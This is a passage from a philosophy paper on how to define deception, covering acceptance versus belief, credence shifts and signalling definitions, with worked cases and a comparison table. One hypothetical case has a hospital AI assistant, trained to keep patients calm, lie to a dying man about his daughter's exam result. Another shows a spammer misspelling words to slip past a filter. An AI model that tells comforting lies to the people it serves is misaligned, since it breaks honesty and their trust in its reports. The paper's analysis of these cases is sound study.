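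We can avoid this by defining observation as exposure to something specific, such as the clear label in the experiment, but the result then depends on what we specify. If researchers put the label in small gray type at the bottom, perhaps only 15 tenants in 100 would phone. A realist would say that most tenants never noticed it. An eliminativist can draw a similar distinction from behavior, by checking whether a tenant can repeat what the label said. So we can define observation neutrally, but the definition we choose affects who counts as accepting what.

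A deeper worry concerns the claim that a target responds to a particular *proposition*. Suppose that strong signalers in the war game are exactly those with more than 100 soldiers. "The signaler is strong" and "the signaler has more than 100 soldiers" are then true in the same settings. A target that knew the rules would learn the same thing from observing either, so it would accept both when a weak signaler defends. Yet a general in the target's position might believe that the signaler is strong without ever having thought about the number of soldiers. Fodor could count these as two beliefs, since they would require different internal sentences, and attribute only the first to her.

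The target's behavior in this game does not determine which of the two propositions the target is responding to, so the modeler chooses the description. That choice is an interpretation of the situation and does not require a view about the target's mind. Given the same model, a realist and an eliminativist will say that the target accepts the same propositions.

A realist and an eliminativist might still choose different models. A realist has an obvious reason to include a variable for who wrote Mack's emails, because Mack says she had a belief about it. An eliminativist needs another reason, which the law could provide. *AI Deception* recommends "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to distinguish AI systems clearly from human employees. If such a law applied to Mack's landlord, the model should include who wrote the emails, whatever was in her mind. But where no rule or interest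 determines which proposition to model, modelers will probably choose one by asking what the target believed.

Some eliminativists reject content altogether. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, for example, doubt that most inner states represent things rather than merely vary with them. They can still apply the definition, because saying that a target accepts a proposition doesn't attribute content to an inner state. The proposition describes the signaler, and the target's *action* varies, or would vary, with whether it is true.

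The philosopher Paul Boghossian has argued that the case against mental content works equally well against the content of sentences. If he is right, an eliminativist of this kind might not be able to say that the proposition "the signaler is strong" is false. But the game can be described without that proposition, by saying that the variable for the signaler's type has the value *weak* and that the target acts as it would if an information link showed it the value *strong*. The argument for neutrality therefore still holds, but only relative to a model and a specified way of observing each variable.

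### Whether acceptance is belief

The causal definition still uses the word "believes" for acceptance, which creates a dilemma. If belief is just acceptance, then people have beliefs, because they plainly accept things in this sense. Eliminativism is then false, and the definition implies realism. If acceptance is something other than belief, then causing someone to accept a falsehood is not the same as causing a false belief, and the definition is about a different subject from the traditional one.

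Early eliminativists faced a similar problem. Richard Rorty seemed to say both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. In 1972, William Lycan and George Pappas argued that he could not hold both views. If the word "sensation" refers to a brain process, then sensations exist, and the view is ordinary materialism.

The claim that acceptance is belief is hard to defend. The program with two rules accepts that the signaler is strong, yet Fodor would not credit it with a belief, and Lewis probably would not either. Dennett comes closest to supporting the claim, but he asks whether attributing beliefs helps us predict a system in general, while the definition concerns a single decision. Horgan and Woodward would object that beliefs cause what people do, whereas acceptance is just a pattern in what they do and would do.

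Churchland's alchemy story counts against redefining "belief" as acceptance and then announcing that beliefs exist, because the clever alchemist defends his theory in the same way. Eliminativists can still agree that people accept things, just as chemists could agree that some substances shine and melt when heated. They object only to using such a disposition to save the old theory.

A defender of the causal definition should therefore say that acceptance is a replacement for belief, not an analysis of it. Scientists often replace everyday notions without claiming to capture what people meant by them. W. V. O. Quine went further, suggesting in *Word and Object* (1960) that there is no real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and eliminating them in favor of bodily states. *Method Before Ontology* defends a related approach to eliminativism, in which researchers revise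 their concepts to fit the evidence before drawing conclusions about what exists. A researcher following this approach can define acceptance, use it to test policies, and leave the question of belief for later.

Stich's doubt also supports this reply. If there is no principled line between revising a notion and abandoning it, there may be no fact about whether acceptance is a revised notion of belief or a substitute for it. The dilemma depends on there being such a fact, but the test for acceptance gives the same result either way.

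The reply successfully defends neutrality in application, but it changes the subject, and this affects how researchers report their results. When the algorithm of Sahbane and colleagues classifies a policy as deceptive, it shows that the policy leads the target to act as though it had observed something false. Saying that the policy gave the target a false *belief* is a further claim, which realists can dispute and eliminativists must deny. The definition would be clearer if it used "accepts" instead of "believes".

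A replacement notion also has to apply to the same cases as the original. When doctors replaced the word "consumption" with "tuberculosis", the new word referred to the same disease. But the people who accept a falsehood may not be the people we would ordinarily call deceived. For example, someone might fully believe a lie but never have occasion to act on it, and so not count as accepting it.

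## Cases in which a functional substitute for belief changes the verdict

The reverse can happen too, since a person can count as accepting a falsehood that she has never believed. To see how often acceptance and belief come apart, we can apply four tests to the same cases:

- *acceptance*, using the three clauses that Sahbane and colleagues restate;
- *credence shift*, which asks whether the signal moved the target's credence away from the truth;
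- *outright belief*, as in the traditional definition; and
- the biological signaling definition, which does not mention belief.

Two of the cases come from the war game and the betting game. The other three, about an insurer, a dying patient and a spam filter, are constructed examples that do not come from the literature.

### Credences in the two games

In the war game, the signaler defends whether it is strong or weak. When the target sees it defend, the target's credence that it is strong should therefore be

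*P*(strong | defends) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9,

which is what it was beforehand. If the signaler is in fact weak, the target accepts a falsehood, but the signal has not moved its credence at all. Judged by the shift in credence, there was no deception.

The bluff does make a difference if the baseline is an honest signal. An honest signaler would have retreated, and the target's credence in strength would have dropped from 0.9 to 0, so the bluff leaves the target much further from the truth. But this baseline is demanding, because anyone who withholds relevant knowledge also leaves other people less well informed than an honest disclosure would. Tarsney seems to have a different baseline in mind, at least for choices, because he considers what the addressee would choose if the speaker did not intervene. That baseline is hard to apply here, since the signaler has to either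 defend or retreat and the target learns from both.

If deception requires outright belief, the verdict is uncertain. A human target with a credence of 0.9 that the signaler is strong might believe it outright, or she might regard the matter as open, as people do with lottery tickets. If she does believe it, she already believed it before the signaler moved, so the signaler deceived her only if keeping a false belief in place counts as deception, as some philosophers think it does.

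The signaling definition requires the target's response to be appropriate if defending means strength, but it is unclear whether defending does mean strength here. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal reliable if it correlates with something that receivers benefit from knowing, and *Alignment of Language Agents* mentions that one way to measure this is to check whether receivers do better on average by attending to the signal than by ignoring it. A target that ignored the signaler and never attacked would also average 0.9, so in this game defending carries no information about strength. Its meaning would have to come from somewhere else, such as a wider population in which weak signalers usually retreat.

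The betting game is much easier. The signaler reports 1 either when the answer is 1 and it reports honestly (probability 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3) or when the answer is 0 and it misreports (probability 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.033). After hearing "1", the target should therefore have a credence of 0.9 in 1, 0.1 in 0, and none in 2.

When the answer is 0, the misreport raises the target's credence in 1 from 1/3 to 0.9 and lowers its credence in 0 from 1/3 to 0.1. It also correctly rules out 2, but the total gap between the target's credences and the truth still grows from 1.33 to 1.8. The target bets on 1, as the signaler wanted, and this would be the right bet if the report were true. All four tests count this as deception if a credence of 0.9 is enough for belief.

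Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it *tends* to move beliefs in the wrong direction, but a report of "1" brings the target closer to the truth nine times in ten. The misreport therefore counts as deceptive only if we consider what such a report tends to do when the answer is 0.

### An honest insurer

Suppose an insurer sells fire policies on behalf of a public fund, which pays the claims. A policy costs $100 a year and covers a loss of $20,000, and the insurer keeps $10 of each premium. A client thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that her house will catch fire this year. The cover is worth $20 to her on average, so she does not want it. The insurer then inspects her wiring and truthfully tells her that the risk is 1 percent. The cover is now worth $200 to her, so she buys it, and no fire occurs that year.

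Hardly anyone would say that the insurer deceived her. But let φ be the proposition that her house will catch fire this year, and check the three clauses:

1. *The insurer intentionally causes her decision.* Reporting the risk earns the insurer $10 and staying silent earns it nothing. If she were certain to buy the policy anyway, silence would also earn $10. By the guarantee test, the insurer intends her to buy.
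2. *She believes φ, and φ is false.* If she had observed that a fire was coming, she would have bought the policy, which is what she did. If she had observed that no fire was coming, she would have kept her $100. So she accepts that there will be a fire, and there is none.
3. *The insurer does not believe φ.* If it had observed that a fire was coming, it would have said so, and if it had observed that none was coming, it would have said that. It actually said "1 percent", which matches neither, so it accepts neither φ nor its negation.

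The restated definition therefore implies that the insurer deceived her. It also implies that the insurer deceived 99 of every 100 clients who received the same honest report, all except the one whose house burned down.

This verdict would change if the insurer cared enough about candor to report the risk even when the sale was certain, because it would then not meet the intention clause. But the definition would still make the mistake of counting the client as falsely believing that her house will catch fire.

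The additions that helped with earlier cases do not correct this. One required that the deceiver have no incentive to influence a target who could observe the truth. The insurer meets that condition, because a client who could see whether a fire was coming would ignore the insurer's figure. Another required that the deceiver be able to make its choice depend on the truth. Under that condition the insurer would no longer count as deceptive, because it cannot foresee fires, but the definition would still attribute the same imaginary belief to the client.

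The error arises because a single choice between two options shows only whether a credence is above or below a threshold, and that threshold depends on the stakes. In the war game, attacking is the better option when the target's credence in strength is below 0.5. For the client, buying is the better option when her credence in a fire is above 100/20,000, or 0.5 percent. The report raised her credence above that threshold but left her 99 percent confident that there would be no fire.

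Under the traditional definition, the insurer did not deceive, since she never believed that there would be a fire. She did not deceive under the signaling definition either, if we take the meaning of "the risk is 1 percent" from ordinary English, because the risk *was* 1 percent.

Credence shift does less well than one might expect, because the honest report moved the client slightly further from the truth. There was no fire, and her credence in one rose from 0.001 to 0.01. Skyrms's formula has the same result, because the report made a false state ten times as probable. He also requires, in a passage that *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) quotes, that the sender benefit "at the expense of the receiver". This client would have saved $100 by knowing that no fire was coming. But clients like her receive an average of $200 in cover for every $100 they pay, so the insurer does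 not profit at the group's expense. Tarsney's version avoids the problem more directly. If the public evidence supports a figure of 1 percent, the report moved her to the credence she would endorse.

### Reading a belief off many choices

Now suppose the premium is $5,000. Someone who had observed that a fire was coming would still buy the policy, because it would save her $15,000, but the client would decline it, because the cover is worth only $200 to her. At this price she acts as though she had observed that there would be no fire, so the definition now implies that she accepts there will be none, even though her evidence is the same at both prices.

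We can get a sensible answer by looking at what she would do at many prices. She would buy at any premium up to $200, whereas someone certain of a fire would pay up to $20,000. Her credence is the ratio of these figures, 0.01.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a general method of this kind in 1926, which Neth sets out in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023). To find someone's credence in an event *E*, we look for a best outcome *b*, a medium outcome *m* and a worst outcome *w*, such that she is indifferent between getting *m* for certain and a bet that gives her *b* if *E* happens and *w* if it does not. If she maximizes expected utility, her credence is

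*p*(*E*) = (*u*(*m*) − *u*(*w*)) / (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)),

where *u* is the utility of each outcome. For the client, let *E* be the event that there is no fire. The best outcome is losing nothing, the worst is losing $20,000, and the medium one is losing $200. If every dollar matters equally to her, the formula gives 19,800/20,000 = 0.99.

But people usually do not value every dollar equally, which is one reason they buy insurance. A client who would pay $400 might have a credence of 0.02, or a credence of 0.01 and a particular dread of losing $20,000 at once. Ramsey therefore first worked out a person's utilities from other choices, using a method that does not require knowing her credences.

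The statistician Leonard Savage used simpler comparisons, which Neth calls *test acts*. We could offer the client a prize if her house catches fire, or the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which 5 of the 1,000 balls are red. If she prefers the bet on the fire, she thinks a fire is more likely than 0.5 percent. The prize has to be something she would want equally with or without a fire. This method also works for someone who cares only about whether an outcome is good or bad. The target in the war game is an example, since its payoff is always 1 or 0. Neth objects that Ramsey's method needs much finer gradations of value, but we could still ask whether the target would rather win if the signaler is strong or if a ball numbered 1 to 85 is drawn from an urn of 100. If its credence that the signaler is strong is 0.9, it would bet on the signaler, but it would choose the urn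 if the winning balls were numbered 1 to 95.

That last choice shows why the repair has to be modest. Someone who had *observed* that the signaler was strong would still bet on the signaler. If accepting a proposition meant making every possible choice as though one had observed it to be true, only people who were completely certain of a proposition would accept it, and the target in the war game would not accept that the signaler was strong.

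A natural compromise is to say that someone accepts a proposition if her choices reveal a credence of at least, say, 0.8. The insurer then doesn't count as deceptive, but both signalers still do, because their targets have credences of 0.9. The cutoff is arbitrary, though, and at 0.95 neither signaler would count as deceptive. The lottery tickets also show that no cutoff makes acceptance equivalent to outright belief.

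Real people also make choices that do not fit Ramsey's assumptions. For example, some prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the second preference implies that 0.1 × *u*($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × *u*($1 million). Adding 0.89 × *u*($1 million) to both sides makes the gamble better than the certain million. In another experiment that Neth describes, most subjects chose a lottery that was worse than the alternative for anyone who prefers more money to less. Neth thinks these people still have credences, and he proves that we can derive precise ones from comparisons like Savage's under much weaker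 assumptions about rationality.

An eliminativist might be able to use some of this. Savage thought that finding one event more probable than another is just having certain preferences, a view Neth calls *constructivism*. *On rereading Savage* (2021) similarly describes his theorem as showing that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves *as if* he had probabilities and utilities, though he need not be aware of either. Ramsey moved in this direction in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

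An eliminativist can therefore say that the client has a "credence" of 0.01 and mean only that the client would buy the insurance at $200 but not at $201. The eliminativist has to understand preferences as dispositions to choose, since she may reject desires as well as beliefs. A realist will say that the same choices measure something in the client's mind, but will get the same number.

Realists about credences may disagree with those who think credences are just patterns of preference that satisfy certain axioms when someone's choices violate those axioms. On the second view she has no credences, whereas a realist can say that she has credences that Ramsey's method cannot detect. Neth's weaker assumptions make such disagreements rarer. Neth thinks that comparisons of probability are psychologically real and that the numbers merely represent them, but his theorem does not require this.

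### A dying patient and a spam filter

A person's choices can reveal a belief only if some of them depend on it. Suppose a man with a few hours to live asks the hospital's bedside assistant, an AI system trained to keep patients calm, whether his daughter passed her bar exam. She failed, but the assistant tells him that she passed. His credence that she passed rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and he relaxes. He has no will to revise and no message to send, and he would do nothing differently if he knew the truth.

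The causal definition does not count this as deception. The man would behave the same way whether he observed that she had passed or failed, so his belief is what Starace and colleagues call unidentifiable. There is also no decision that the assistant could have intended. Under the traditional definition, a nurse who told him the same thing on purpose would have deceived him, and so would the assistant, if it can have the required intention.

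A modeler might try to fix this by including what the man would say if asked about the exam. He would say "she passed", and he would have said "she failed" if he had observed that, so he now accepts the falsehood. But the assistant still does not meet the intention clause, because its reward depends on his being calm, not on his answer. If he were certain to say "she passed" but the truth would still upset him, the assistant would have the same reason to lie. To count the lie as deception, the modeler would have to treat growing calm as a decision, even though it isn't one.

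Savage's test acts could reveal a dying man's credence if he cared about the prizes. Philosophers who reject preference-based accounts of credence often cite a Zen monk who has no preferences and yet is more confident of some things than others. A dying man who no longer minds how anything turns out would be close to such a monk.

The signaling definition counts this case as deception because it requires only a response. The man relaxes, which would be appropriate if his daughter had passed, and this raises the assistant's reward, but she did not pass. The definition applies even though the lie leaves him better off. Kenton and colleagues include white lies because they would rather know whether an AI system's statements are true, and they think such systems should still be able to benefit people without deceiving them in most cases.

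The disagreement is reversed for a spam filter that blocks any message with a spam score above 0.5. A spammer's message scores 0.97. He changes "free money" to "fr3e m0ney", the score drops to 0.2, and the filter delivers the message. The filter would also have delivered it if a trusted tester had marked it as legitimate, and would have blocked it if the tester had marked it as spam. If we treat those marks as observations, the filter accepts that the message is legitimate. The spammer does not accept this, and he intended the delivery, since he would not have altered the spelling if delivery were certain. He therefore deceived the filter if it counts as an agent, as it might when we include the people who retrain it. The signaling definition gives the same verdict without assuming that the filter is an agent.

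Few people would say that the filter *believed* anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* ties belief to prediction, and a simple filter's scoring rule predicts its behavior better than attributing beliefs to it would. Smith and colleagues add that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead". The spammer does have beliefs, but their definition also requires a false belief in the other party, so he can deceive only someone who reads the message. Chen and colleagues' survey, *AI Deception*, describes systems that "functionally" induce false beliefs, which might include the filter's. Whether there was a shift in credence depends on whether a spam score is a credence or just a number that the filter compares with 0.5.

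### What a rule against deception protects

We can judge these verdicts partly by asking what a rule against deception would protect in each case. It might protect the accuracy of people's beliefs, their control over their own choices, or their freedom from harm.

Tarsney separates manipulation from causing false beliefs. He calls a statement *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behavior further from what she would endorse after seeing all the relevant public information and having time to think. For example, he relies so heavily on navigation apps that one could easily steer him past a particular restaurant. That would interfere with his choice of route even if he believed nothing false about the restaurant. Manipulation also differs from harm. A system that exaggerated the short-term benefits of exercise might improve someone's health and still lead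 her to do something she would not endorse if well informed.

According to Starace and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. The lie to the dying man would fall outside that prohibition because it neither materially distorts his behavior nor causes significant harm.

In both games, deception lowers the target's payoff and reduces its control over its choice. A target that knew the truth would attack the weak signaler in the war game and bet on 0 in the other game. Averaged over all cases, the deceived target gets 0.9 in each game, whereas it would get 1 with an honest signaler. This is a good reason to count the bluff in the war game as deception, even though it did not shift the target's credence.

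The insurer's report harms no interest that the rule could protect. It gave the client a better estimate of the risk and led her to a purchase that she would endorse on the evidence. Forbidding such reports would leave people like her without insurance worth twice its price. The definition is therefore wrong to classify the report as deceptive, and it needs the repair or a similar one.

In the spam filter case, the rule protects the filter's users. Fooling the filter exposes them to messages they chose not to receive, some of which will cost them money. This happens whether or not the filter has beliefs.

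An eliminativist can restate most of these reasons. Losing money, health or a home does not depend on having beliefs. If she rejects desires too, she would have more difficulty with an account of harm as the frustration of desires. She can also restate control over choices in Tarsney's terms, because he designed his conditions so that researchers could put people in them, or close to them, and see what they do. "What the client would endorse" becomes what the client would choose for her actual situation after someone had shown her the evidence and given her time to consider it. If control means acting on one's own beliefs and values, as some accounts of autonomy hold, this restatement leaves out part of what control is.

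Accurate belief is the hardest to restate in other terms, and in the dying man's case it may be all that matters. If he had asked to hear the truth, an eliminativist could point to that request. She could also argue that an assistant that tells comforting lies is less useful to the next patient, who may have to choose a treatment. Both are reasonable grounds for a rule against such lies, and neither requires anyone to have beliefs.

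But suppose he never asked for honesty and nobody else will ever find out. Many people would still think it regrettable that he died believing something false about his daughter. An eliminativist cannot say this. She might hope that neuroscience will find a successor to belief that can be more or less accurate, which the rule could then protect. Otherwise, she has to conclude that this lie wronged nobody. Some realists would agree, because they think such a lie is kind, but they can at least say what the man lost by it.

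### The verdicts compared

The table uses the causal definition without the repair and measures credence shift from just before the signal. For outright belief, the deceiver is assumed to have the required intention.

| Case | Acceptance | Credence shift | Outright belief | Signaling definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War game: weak signaler defends | Deception | Not deception | Deception only if 0.9 is enough for belief and maintaining a belief counts | Deception if defending means strength |
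| Betting game: signaler misreports | Deception | Deception | Deception if 0.9 is enough for belief | Deception |
| Honest insurer | Deception | Deception if measured against the outcome, but not if measured against the evidence | Not deception | Not deception |
| Dying patient | Not deception | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| Spam filter | Deception | Deception if a spam score is a credence | Not deception on most accounts of belief | Deception |
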